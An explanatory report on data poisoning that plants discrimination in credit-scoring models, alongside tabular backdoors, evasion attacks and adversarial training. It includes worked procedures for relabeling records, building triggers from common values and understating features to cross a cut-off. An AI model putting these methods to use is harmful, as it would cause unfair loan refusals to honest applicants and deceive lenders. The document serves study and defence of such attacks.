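# Data poisoning attacks that make credit-scoring and other models discriminate

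## What does it mean to plant discrimination in a model through its training data?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Most early research on it concerned attackers who wanted a model to make more mistakes. A smaller line of work, most of it from 2019 onwards, concerns attackers who want a model to make particular mistakes about particular people, such as refusing loans to single men or rating women as worse risks than men with the same finances. The attacker plants a false link between a personal characteristic and an outcome in the training records, and the model learns it during ordinary training, so the attacker does not need to tamper with the finished model or the applications it later receives. In *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019) named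 the simplest version a contamination attack, in which the poisoned data ties a chosen attribute value to a chosen label.

### Records, scores and a cut-off

A credit-scoring model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. A lender builds one from records of past loans. Each record holds features, which are what the lender knew about the borrower at the time, and a label, which is what happened afterwards. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that nobody can measure creditworthiness directly, so lenders use a stand-in as the label, such as whether the borrower defaulted within a certain time.

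The traditional credit-scoring model is a scorecard. *About Credit Scorecards*, a guide from the software company MathWorks, describes it as a lookup table that turns each of a borrower's characteristics into points, which add up to the score. In a typical FICO score, the standard American one, payment history counts for about 35 percent, amounts owed for 30, length of credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026) by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. Newer models also use mobile-money transactions, utility bills or phone use, and machine learning sets the weights.

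A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a cut-off. The Zambian lender Eshandi, one of IFC's case studies, automatically approves very small loans when its model's score is above 0.9. Raising the cut-off lets in fewer people who will default but turns away more who would have repaid.

### How a false pattern turns into refusals

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans, 200 of them to single men. The default rate was 20 percent both for single men (40 of 200) and for everybody else (160 of 800), so a model trained on this file should give no weight to sex or marital status. An attacker then adds 100 invented records of single men who defaulted. The file now contains 140 defaults among 300 single men, or 47 percent, while the rate for everybody else is still 20 percent. If the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 40 percent, a single man with ordinary finances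 who would have been approved before is now refused, even though real single men repay as often as they did.

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, does this sort of counting explicitly. For an applicant in group s with features x₁, x₂ and so on, it computes a score for each possible label y:

P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = y) × P(X₂ = x₂ | Y = y) × …

It then picks the label with the larger score. The attack mainly changes the second factor. In the example, single men made up 20 percent of the defaulters before the attack and 47 percent after it, while their share of the repayers stayed at 20 percent.

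*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) proves that an attacker who can add unlimited training records can make a naive Bayes classifier decide by group alone. In the added records, one group always has the good outcome and the other always has the bad one. The attacker also keeps the two outcomes equally common overall and chooses the remaining features so that they carry no information about the outcome. As these records accumulate, the ratio of the favored group's share of good outcomes to its share of bad outcomes grows without limit, and the other features stop mattering. Because the proof assumes unlimited records and covers only naive Bayes, it establishes the direction of the effect but gives little indication of how many records an attacker would need. Logistic regression and neural networks adjust weights to reduce errors on the training data, rather than counting records as naive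 Bayes does. They can still learn the planted pattern, because using a feature that predicts the label in that data reduces those errors whether or not the pattern is real.

Deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic (such as sex or race) on which the law restricts unequal treatment, does not reliably prevent discrimination, because other features usually encode the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this remedy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. A feature that encodes the protected attribute is called a proxy, and the standard American example is the zip code, which can stand in for race. Combinations of features are harder to spot, because no single column need look suspicious. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Talia Gillis in which the variables in US mortgage data, taken together,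 predicted an applicant's race better than the zip code did.

How much proxies help an attacker depends on how the attacker made the false records. If the attacker picks borrowers at random and overwrites their sex and marital-status fields, the rest of each record still describes a random borrower, so a lender that deletes those two fields should remove most of the planted link. If the attacker instead takes the records of real single men and changes "repaid" to "defaulted", the link is harder to remove, because the false defaults are also tied to the addresses, incomes and spending habits that single men tend to have, and those columns stay in the file.

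### Measuring the gap

Whether a model discriminates, and by how much, depends on what one compares. Poisoning experiments mostly use four measures, all of which can be computed from one small table. The table describes an invented lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups, A (the advantaged group) and B, and includes whether each applicant would have repaid a loan. The last column gives the decisions for group B after a poisoning attack that leaves the decisions for group A unchanged.

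| | Group A | Group B | Group B after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| – approved | 72 | 48 | 36 |
| Would default | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| – approved | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total approved, of 100 | 80 | 56 | 40 |

Two rates within each group do most of the work. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves: 72/80 = 0.90 in group A and 48/60 = 0.80 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves: 8/20 = 0.40 and 8/40 = 0.20. (Kumar and colleagues use "false positive" the other way round, for a qualified applicant whom the lender turns down.)

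| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | B's approval rate ÷ A's approval rate | 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70 | 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50 |
| Statistical parity difference | Difference between the approval rates | 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Gap in true positive rate | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Equalized odds difference | Larger of the gaps in true and false positive rate | larger of 0.10 and 0.20 = 0.20 | both gaps are 0.30 |

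For the ratio, 1 means equal treatment and lower is worse. For the three differences, 0 means equal treatment and higher is worse. The attack barely changes the lender's overall accuracy, which falls from 82 percent (164 correct decisions for 200 applicants) to 78 percent (156 correct), while group B's approval rate drops by 16 percentage points.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Solans, Biggio and Castillo designed the attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) to lower this ratio, partly because some countries have written the criterion into law. The invented lender is already below 0.8 before the attack, since group B would need 64 approvals to reach it.

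That failure arises partly because fewer people in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, for a ratio of 0.75, and would also fail. Hardt and colleagues object to comparing raw approval rates for this reason, and because a lender can equalize the rates by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They instead propose equalized odds, which requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the decision not depend on the group. The perfect lender passes that test with a difference of zero. Equal opportunity is a looser version that applies only to people who would repay. Of the four measures, it is the closest to American lending cases, in which courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, according to Kumar and colleagues.

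A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fill in the whole table. Outside mortgages, US rules as of 2022 also mostly kept lenders from asking about race or sex, which makes any of these gaps hard for a lender to see in its own decisions. The papers also use the abbreviation "EOD" differently. It means the equalized odds difference in Chan and Tong, and the equal opportunity difference in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020). On the clean half of the table above, the two measures are 0.20 and 0.10.

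### What the attacker controls, knows and spends

Attack papers differ in how much power they grant the attacker, and their results are hard to interpret without that information. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, study two attackers with fairly limited power. One can only choose which genuine records enter the training set, while the other can also flip their labels. They exclude attackers who invent whole records because forging loan applications may not be realistic, whereas someone inside the collection process could keep some records and drop others. An attacker who only selects records is hard to detect because every record is true, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) considers more powerful attackers. It distinguishes control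 of labels, control of features and control of both, and studies the last as the most general case.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design, and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker has data similar to the training data. Solans and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge and a weaker one who sees neither the model nor its training set but has a sample from the same population. The weaker attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, and designs poisoned records against it, relying on them to have a similar effect on the real model. Solans and colleagues call this black-box, though it fits NIST's gray-box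 description better. Access to such a sample is not a demanding assumption in lending, because a rival lender already holds similar records.

The third quantity is the poisoning budget, written ε: the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. It is easy to misread as a percentage of the training set. If there are n clean records, the attacker adds εn, the total is n + εn, and the poisoned share is

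εn / (n + εn) = ε / (1 + ε)

In the earlier example, the 100 false records added to 1,000 real ones are a budget of 0.1, or 9.1 percent of the training set. With a budget of 0.5, a third of the training set is false, and with a budget of 1, half of it is. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* instead reports the share of the whole. Hayes and Ohrimenko have the attacker overwrite existing records, so the training set does not grow, and 10 percent contamination in their experiments corresponds to a budget of about 0.11.

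Large poisoning budgets deserve some suspicion. Chan and Tong's main comparison uses ε = 1, which for a bank would mean one forged loan record for every genuine one. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks* defends large poisoned fractions by pointing out that training data often comes from sensors and industrial equipment that an attacker could take over. That defense applies less well to a bank's loan records, unless a large share of them arrives in one delivery from outside.

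### Ways in, and reasons to bother

Lenders sometimes train models on data from other organizations. They can pool their records to train a shared model without seeing each other's data, the setting Hayes and Ohrimenko study. Lenders also depend on outside suppliers. IFC mapped 448 firms that build credit scores from non-traditional data, much of it from mobile-money services, digital wallets and shop payment systems, and 60 percent of these firms offer scoring and lending software to financial partners. IFC recommends more sharing of such data, with users' consent, because it brings in borrowers with no credit history, but this also increases the number of organizations whose records end up in training sets.

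Applicants are less able to poison the data. They fill in many of the features and can lie about them, but the label depends on what happens to the loan, so an applicant who wants a "defaulted" label has to get a loan and then default on it. Human labellers can poison the data more easily. Solans and colleagues mention annotators who systematically mislabel pictures of people with a certain skin color, and Chang and colleagues mention people whose decisions on individual cases later serve as training labels. Lending data can be vulnerable in a similar way. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so many lenders estimate how they would have done and add those estimates to the training data, a practice known as reject inference. These estimates should be easier to skew than payment histories are to falsify.

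Researchers have suggested several motives for such an attack. Hayes and Ohrimenko imagine a bank that wants the customers its rivals will wrongly turn away. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that some attackers could profit from biased credit or loan decisions. They note that the same technique can be reversed to help a disadvantaged group, which would suit somebody who wants to favor their own. They also describe an attacker who wants to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. The bank has to protect the model's accuracy so that the discrimination stays hidden for as long as possible, whereas the attacker trying to discredit an agency wants people to find the discrimination and may not mind if the model gets worse in other ways too.

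### Planted bias and inherited bias

Models discriminate without any attacker, and far more research exists on that problem. Kumar and colleagues describe several ways it happens. The labels may record somebody's prejudice, as when a hiring model learns from the reviews of a manager who is biased against women. Some groups may have few records, because fewer of their members ever got credit, and the model then predicts worse for them. The features may mean different things in different groups. The result can even go the other way: Kumar and colleagues cite Rambachan and Roth, who suggest that where past lenders were biased against a group, a model trained only on approved applicants may under some conditions favor it. (A plausible reason is that only that group's strongest applicants got through.)

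Bias is inherited when the training file accurately records an unfair or incomplete history, and planted when somebody deliberately makes the file differ from that history. None of the four measures can distinguish the two, since either can produce the same disparate impact ratio of, say, 0.50. Solans and colleagues use this overlap to suggest that their attack can also serve as a worst-case model of honest labelling mistakes. The two kinds of bias need different repairs, however. Inherited bias tends to run through the whole file, so the lender has to rethink what it predicts or how it weights the records. Planted bias may be confined to a limited set of records that the lender could in principle find and remove, although the attacker may have chosen records that are hard to find.

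### The datasets

Four public datasets recur in the experiments:

- German Credit has 20 attributes for each of 1,000 people and a label of good or bad credit.
- UCI Credit Card has 30,000 customers, with age, education, marital status, sex and payment history, and a label for whether the customer defaulted on a payment.
- Adult has census-style records with age, education, occupation, race and sex, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
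- COMPAS, which the newsroom ProPublica published, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years.

Only German Credit and UCI Credit Card are about lending, and German Credit covers just 1,000 people. Chan and Tong, and Mehrabi and colleagues, each hold back a fifth of them for testing. Roughly 64 of those 200 people belong to the less represented sex, so one changed decision moves that group's approval rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

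## How does this differ from attacking a finished model?

A contamination attack is over before the lender starts using the model. In an evasion attack, the model is trained on data nobody has tampered with, and an attacker later alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker uses poisoned records to train the model to respond to a trigger, such as a rare combination of values, and somebody later submits an input that contains the trigger. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

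The table compares how the three could change a lender's decision on a loan application.

| | Evasion | Backdoor | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | At the time of the application | Before training, and again at the time of the application | Before training only |
| What the attacker changes | The application, for example by overstating income | Training records, and later the application, which must contain the trigger | Training records |
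| Who benefits | An applicant whom the lender would have refused | Anybody who knows the trigger | The attacker, for example a rival lender that picks up the refused customers |
| Who is hurt | The lender, if the applicant defaults | The lender, if the applicant defaults | Honest applicants with the targeted characteristic, and the lender that loses their business |
| How long the effect lasts | One application, though the same trick may work again until the lender changes the model | As long as the lender uses the model or retrains on the same records | As long as the lender uses the model or retrains on the same records |
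| What repairs it | Checking what applicants state; perturbation training | Removing the poisoned records and retraining, or editing the model | Removing or correcting the poisoned records and retraining |

In evasion and backdoor attacks, the applicant is cheating, and a lender that checks the application carefully may notice, whereas contamination works through honest applicants whose applications contain nothing unusual. Hayes and Ohrimenko distinguish their attack from backdoors because the inputs that produce the attacker's chosen answer should occur naturally among the victims' own records. Contamination may also outlast the model, because a lender that refuses single men collects no repayment records from them, so its later training data will contain little that could correct the false pattern.

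### Triggers made of ordinary values

In an image, a backdoor trigger can be a small patch that no normal photograph contains. A loan record contains only feature values, so the trigger has to be made from those. An impossible value would work, but *CatBack* (2025), one of the few papers on backdoors in tabular data, points out that such values are easy to spot as outliers.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, avoided this problem by combining common values. They set the three features that mattered most to the prediction to their most frequent values, after checking that no clean record had all three of those values, and gave the altered records the label they wanted. One of their four main datasets holds 589,000 loans, and their motivating example is an applicant who manipulates a model to get a loan. In most of their tests, poisoning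 at most 3 percent of the training records made the model assign the chosen label to nearly every record that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed, so a lender that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

They also tried to repair a poisoned model without retraining it from scratch, using forest-cover data rather than loan data. They removed the neurons that were least active on clean data and then trained the remaining ones on 20,000 clean records. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7 to 4.2 percent, and the model's accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

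Contamination and this kind of backdoor both work by tying a combination of feature values to a label. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from the insurance industry, concludes that for tabular data the border between backdoors and poisoning without a trigger is not completely clear. The difference is that a backdoor attacker wants a combination that no honest customer has, because accidental approvals or refusals could expose the attack, while a contamination attacker wants one that many honest customers have.

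### Searching for a change that moves the score

An evasion attack on a credit model is a search for a small, permitted change to an application that moves its score across the cut-off. Take the earlier cut-off of 40 percent estimated risk, and suppose a logistic regression puts an applicant at 43 percent. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are −0.282 at a risk of 43 percent and −0.405 at 40 percent. The applicant therefore needs to lower them by about 0.124. If the debt-to-income ratio has a weight of 1.5 and the used share of the card limit a weight of 1.0, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then understating each by 0.05 lowers the log-odds by 0.125. The estimated risk falls to just under 40 percent and the lender approves the loan. (If the applicant had really paid off some debt, the risk might have fallen too. It is evasion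 when the application changes and the risk does not.)

For larger models, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each feature would move the model's answer. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) shifts every changeable feature by the same amount, in whichever direction helps, in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule for each step as

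xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the application after t steps, y its true label, θ the model's weights and η the step size. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is. For an applicant who will default, raising the loss means raising the model's predicted probability of repayment. Π moves the result back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

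An attacker who cannot see the gradient can submit many inputs and watch the decisions. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Few lenders would let one person apply that often, but an attacker could practise on a surrogate model. Real attackers may not use optimization at all. NIST cites researchers who found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The equivalent in lending would be overstating one's income.

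An attacker has much less freedom to alter credit data than images. An applicant can misstate income or the purpose of the loan, but cannot edit a repayment history held by a credit bureau. Categorical fields must contain valid categories, and some features depend on others, so changing income should also change the debt-to-income ratio. An attack that ignores these rules produces invalid records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran a query-based attack on network-traffic records, and without constraints it put values as high as 247,739 into a field that holds a category. A constrained version kept the field valid and took little more time. Some attacks on tabular data enforce the rules by subtracting a penalty from the attacker's objective for each violation. A review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), describes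 a credit-scoring attack that pursues four goals at once: change the decision, change the application as little as possible, obey the rules of the data and gain a larger overdraft.

### Perturbation training

The usual defence is to train the model on inputs altered to fool it. The literature calls this adversarial training, but the same name also covers a method in which a second network tries to infer something from the model's outputs, so "perturbation training" is clearer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put it in the form that most later work uses:

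min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over the training records. The inner part finds the change δ that makes the model's answer to each record as wrong as possible, and the outer part sets the weights θ to minimize this worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between using PGD to alter a batch of records and adjusting the weights on the altered batch with an ordinary training step. If the loss is smooth, a theorem guarantees that these steps move the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet that condition, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in the paper's experiments.

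According to NIST, the method requires extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. NIST also notes a trade-off between robustness and fairness guarantees.

### The Lending Club experiments

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested perturbation training on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. The models were logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer (the architecture behind language models) adapted to tables.

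The attacks could change only six features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of the card limit used, loan purpose and zip code. Three of the attacks used gradients. FGSM and PGD shifted features, up to a fixed limit, to make defaulters look like repayers, while DeepFool searched for the smallest change that would cross the model's decision boundary. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, represented crude manipulation or bad data. It pushed some values to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories, without aiming for a particular prediction.

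The limit for FGSM and PGD was 0.1 on features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which may not be small in dollars. The highest income in the raw file is $8.7 million and the median is $64,000, so a tenth of the raw range would be about $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before rescaling, so the actual dollar limit depends on which values they removed.

For each kind of model, they trained one version on clean data and five on a mixture of 80 percent clean and 20 percent attacked records. Four of the five used a single attack each, and the last used all of them. This is simpler than the full min-max procedure. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. Guessing would score 0.5. The table omits the FGSM results because they nearly match those for PGD.

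| Model | Training data | Clean test | PGD test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| | PGD | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.855 |
| | Noise | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
| Neural network | Clean | 0.901 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| | PGD | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
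| | Noise | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | Clean | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| | PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| | Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Without any defence, the attacks moderately reduced AUC but did more damage to the share of defaulters caught, which is what a lender cares about. For the transformer, that share fell from 76 percent on clean data to 66 percent under PGD and 51 percent under DeepFool.

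After training on PGD, the models scored much higher under PGD than on clean data, which looks too good to be true. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift features by a fixed amount, and that the model learns to recognize the shift. Their figures suggest another reason. Each undefended model correctly classified the same share of repaid loans before and after the gradient attacks, so the attacks apparently altered only the defaulters' records, which made signs of tampering evidence of default. Real applicants who would repay also exaggerate, so that clue would be much weaker. The researchers put more trust in the smaller gains from training on DeepFool, which leaves no fixed pattern. This training raised the transformer's AUC under DeepFool from 0.856 to 0.907.

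Models trained on PGD attacks did no better against noise than undefended models, and training on noise gave no useful protection against PGD. Mixed training was the best compromise for the neural network and the transformer, so the researchers recommend it to lenders who do not know which attack to expect.

Mixed training did little harm to performance on clean data by most measures. The transformer's accuracy went from 82.4 to 82.5 percent and the neural network's from 81.5 to 83.4 percent. Accuracy makes the result look better than it is, though, because about four in five borrowers repay, so a model can gain accuracy by approving more people. On clean data, the neural network caught 72 percent of defaulters, down from 77 percent.

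Repeating the experiment on loans from Prosper, a similar company, gave the same broad pattern with much weaker models. The undefended neural network's AUC was 0.698 on clean data, 0.587 under PGD and 0.545 under DeepFool. Mixed training raised the AUC under both attacks to about 0.76 and left the clean AUC unchanged. The transformer gained far less on the Prosper data than on the Lending Club data.

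These experiments all concern evasion. None involved poisoning the training records with false links, so they provide no evidence about whether the same training would protect a lender against poisoned data.

### Exploiting a bias that nobody planted

Some attacks fit none of the three columns. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) took a finished image classifier that separates safe pictures from unsafe ones and made it sort faces by demographic group. They changed neither the model nor its training data. They used an automated search, which could need up to 26 million queries, to find a visual overlay that made the classifier respond differently to different groups when they added it to every photograph. The classifier's answers distinguished Black from white faces with up to 86 percent accuracy, and identified gender and whether a person was over 25 with about 65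 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, although nobody planted it. The attacker acts only on inputs, as in evasion, but relies on group differences that the model learned in training, as in poisoning. Protecting the training data from tampering would not prevent the attack. The result is weaker evidence that the classifier is biased than the paper's title suggests, because the same method also made a model trained on handwritten digits distinguish the letter A from the letter B. But in all 12 runs on ethnicity, the search matched white faces with the "unsafe" answer, a pattern the researchers think deserves further investigation.

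### Why robustness to evasion leaves planted links in place

Perturbation training teaches a model to keep giving the answer in the training label when the input changes slightly. NIST describes the method as using altered examples "with their correct labels", but a contamination attack makes some of those labels false. If the file contains invented single men who defaulted, the method treats their defaults as true and trains the model to keep predicting default when their stated incomes vary a little.

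The set of permitted changes causes another problem, which is easy to see in logistic regression. Write the label as y = +1 for repayment and −1 for default, and the model's score as w·x + b, where a positive score predicts repayment. The model is right when y(w·x + b) is positive. If an applicant can shift each feature in a changeable set M by up to ε, the worst shift reduces that quantity by

ε × Σ |wⱼ|, summed over the features j in M

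Training against this worst case therefore penalizes weight on income and card debt, but not weight on sex or marital status if the lender has classed them as features that applicants cannot change. The model can reduce its worst-case loss by relying more on those fixed features, and a planted link makes them look informative.

Research on other kinds of model has found similar results, with exceptions. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that perturbation training can make deep models rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the label but don't determine it, such as the background of a picture. This happened when the training limited the total size of the change, but only under some conditions when it limited the change to each feature separately, as FGSM and PGD did in the Lending Club experiments. *On the Effects of Adversarial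 Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) looked at smaller changes and found counterexamples. Neither paper studied links that an attacker had planted. This report later covers experiments that combine perturbation training with poisoned data.

A lender's evasion tests are unlikely to reveal discrimination caused by poisoning. These tests vary an applicant's income and debts to see whether the decision changes, so a model that refuses single men at every income would pass them.

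## How can one dishonest lender taint a model that several lenders share?

A bank with 2,000 past loans could train a better credit model with ten times as many, but the other records are confidential and held by its competitors. Hayes and Ohrimenko study a system in which each bank sends its records to a central server, which trains a single model on all of them and shows the records to nobody. But one of the banks may send false records. In their example, a malicious bank links an attribute such as gender or race to rejected mortgage applications, and the other banks then use the shared model and turn away customers they should have kept.

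### An honest server and a dishonest bank

The server in this setting works as it should. The parties agree on the training code, and each can read it beforehand to check for hidden tricks. The server can run the code inside a secure processor, which shields the data even from the company that owns the machine and lets each party confirm which code is running before sending anything. These precautions keep the records private and protect the computation from tampering, but they don't ensure that the records are true. They even help the attacker, because they prevent the other banks from seeing the records it sent.

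Each party also sends a validation set, which is a batch of records the server uses only for testing. The server trains a joint model on all the parties' training records and a local model for each party on that party's training records alone. It then compares the joint model with each party's local model on that party's validation set. If the joint model makes fewer errors, the party receives it. Otherwise the party receives its local model and gains nothing from joining.

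This release rule constrains the attacker, because the attack only works on parties that receive the joint model. If a bank sent pure noise, the joint model might be too inaccurate for any party to receive. But the rule is based on total errors across all customers. A model trained on ten banks' records can misjudge single men and still make fewer total errors than a model trained on one bank's records.

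The attacker only has to alter the records it sends. It does not need to know the other parties' data or see inside the model. Hayes and Ohrimenko consider groups of up to about twenty parties. In a pool of hundreds or thousands, each party would supply too little data to have much influence.

### How the attacker alters the records

The attacker chooses the attribute values to target (single and male), a label (default) and a budget, which is the number of records it will alter. It then works through its own file in this order:

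1. It takes records that already have the chosen label and overwrites their attributes. A married woman who defaulted becomes a single man who defaulted.
2. If any budget is left, it takes records with another label and overwrites both the attributes and the label. A married woman who repaid also becomes a single man who defaulted.

With text, the attacker inserts a chosen word instead of overwriting an attribute.

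About 22 percent of the customers in the UCI Credit Card data defaulted, so a party with 2,000 records would have roughly 440 defaulters. A budget of 1,000 would use up all of them and then turn about 560 customers who repaid into defaulters. Followed to the letter, the procedure leaves a file in which half the customers defaulted and every one of the defaulters is a single man. Anybody who opened that file would be suspicious, but in this setting nobody does. (Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried some simple statistical checks, which worked better against large contaminations than small ones.)

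### What the experiments found

Hayes and Ohrimenko measure success by contamination accuracy:

contamination accuracy = (records with the chosen attribute values that the model gives the chosen label) ÷ (all records with the chosen attribute values)

For the planted link "single men default", this is the share of single men who the model predicts will default. Hayes and Ohrimenko computed it on validation records that the attacker had not altered.

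They split 20,000 records from UCI Credit Card evenly among ten parties and kept another 10,000 for validation. They did the same with Adult, but changed the task from predicting income to predicting which of four education levels a person had, and planted a link between being Black and the lowest level. The third dataset was internet newsgroup posts on 20 topics, with about 1,075 posts for each party. The attacker tied the words "Computer" and "BMW" to the baseball topic. The models were neural networks, and the results are averages over 50 runs with different random splits.

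| Data | Planted link | Contamination accuracy, clean pool | With 5% of the pool contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | Single men default | 11% | 23% |
| Adult | Black people have little education | 0% | 22% |
| Newsgroup posts | "Computer" means baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Newsgroup posts | "BMW" means baseball | 0% | 38% |

The joint model still had higher validation accuracy than the local models in all these tests, so the victims would have received it. This advantage shrank as the number of false records grew.

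Five percent is a small share of the pool, but it amounts to 1,000 of 20,000 records, or half of the malicious party's own data. An attacker who could alter only 5 percent of its own records would contaminate 0.5 percent of the pool.

Contamination accuracy also does not compare groups. If the model had started to predict default for 23 percent of customers in every group, the figure for single men would be the same, and nobody would call that discrimination against them. This makes the lending result particularly hard to interpret. The clean model predicted default for only 11 percent of single men, although 22 percent of all customers actually defaulted, so the contaminated model's 23 percent is not high in itself. Some of the additional predictions may have been correct, because the measure counts single men who would default along with those who would repay. The model probably did treat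 single men worse relative to others, since the attacker's false records were designed to have that effect, but measuring the difference would require the figures for everybody else. None of the four measures of discrimination described earlier can be calculated from contamination accuracy alone.

### A small number of false labels can be enough

The attack can move applicants across a lender's cut-off, as a simple example shows. Suppose ten lenders each hold 2,000 records, including 400 for single men, and 20 percent of borrowers in every group default. Each lender's file contains 80 single men who defaulted and 320 who repaid. One lender relabels its 320 single men who repaid as "defaulted" and changes nothing else.

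| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single men in the pool | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| – marked as defaulters | 800 | 1,120 |
| Default rate, single men | 20% | 28% |
| Default rate, everybody else | 20% | 20% |

The attacker has changed 320 of 20,000 labels, or 1.6 percent. If the lenders refuse anyone with an estimated risk above 25 percent, the attack moves a single man with ordinary finances from safely below the cut-off to above it.

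The release rule might not detect any of this. Suppose the server counts an error whenever the outcome predicted to be more likely does not happen. Repayment is more likely than default whether the risk is 20 or 28 percent, so the prediction for this borrower stays the same in the server's test. Only the lender's decision changes, because its cut-off is stricter than the test's.

The size of the group matters a lot. If the true default rate is p and one of n equally large lenders marks all its single men as defaulters, the pooled rate for single men becomes

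p + (1 − p) / n

When p is 20 percent, a single dishonest lender can push the rate past 25 percent in a group of up to 15 lenders. In a group of 20, the rate reaches only 24 percent, so the attacker would need a partner to pass 25 percent.

Hayes and Ohrimenko's procedure goes further by also relabeling other customers as single men. With a budget of 1,000 records, half of the attacker's file, the pool would contain about 4,800 supposed single men with a default rate of 36 percent. The rate for everybody else would fall to 19 percent, because every defaulter in the attacker's file would now be listed as a single man. But most of the false single men would be other people with two fields overwritten, so deleting the sex and marital status columns would remove more of the link than in the ten-lender example.

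### Federated learning

Hayes and Ohrimenko note that their attacker has to commit to its false records before training starts, but that an attacker who took part in training could adjust the attack along the way. This is possible in federated learning, where each party trains the model on its own records without sharing them. In each round, a server sends every party the current model. Each party trains it a little further and returns the resulting change in the model's weights, and the server averages the changes and applies them.

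The standard way to average, known as FedAvg, gives each party influence in proportion to its number of records:

new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × updateₖ

Here nₖ is the number of records that party k holds and n is the total. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, point out that if the largest parties' updates are biased, this average passes the bias on to everyone. Their rule, FairFed, shifts influence toward parties whose own fairness score is close to the score for the whole pool. They mostly use the equal opportunity difference, the gap in true positive rates. If Δₖ is the distance between party k's score and the overall one, each round changes the party's weight by

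new weight = old weight − β × (Δₖ − average Δ)

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. A larger β makes fairness count more, and when β is 0 the rule is the same as FedAvg.

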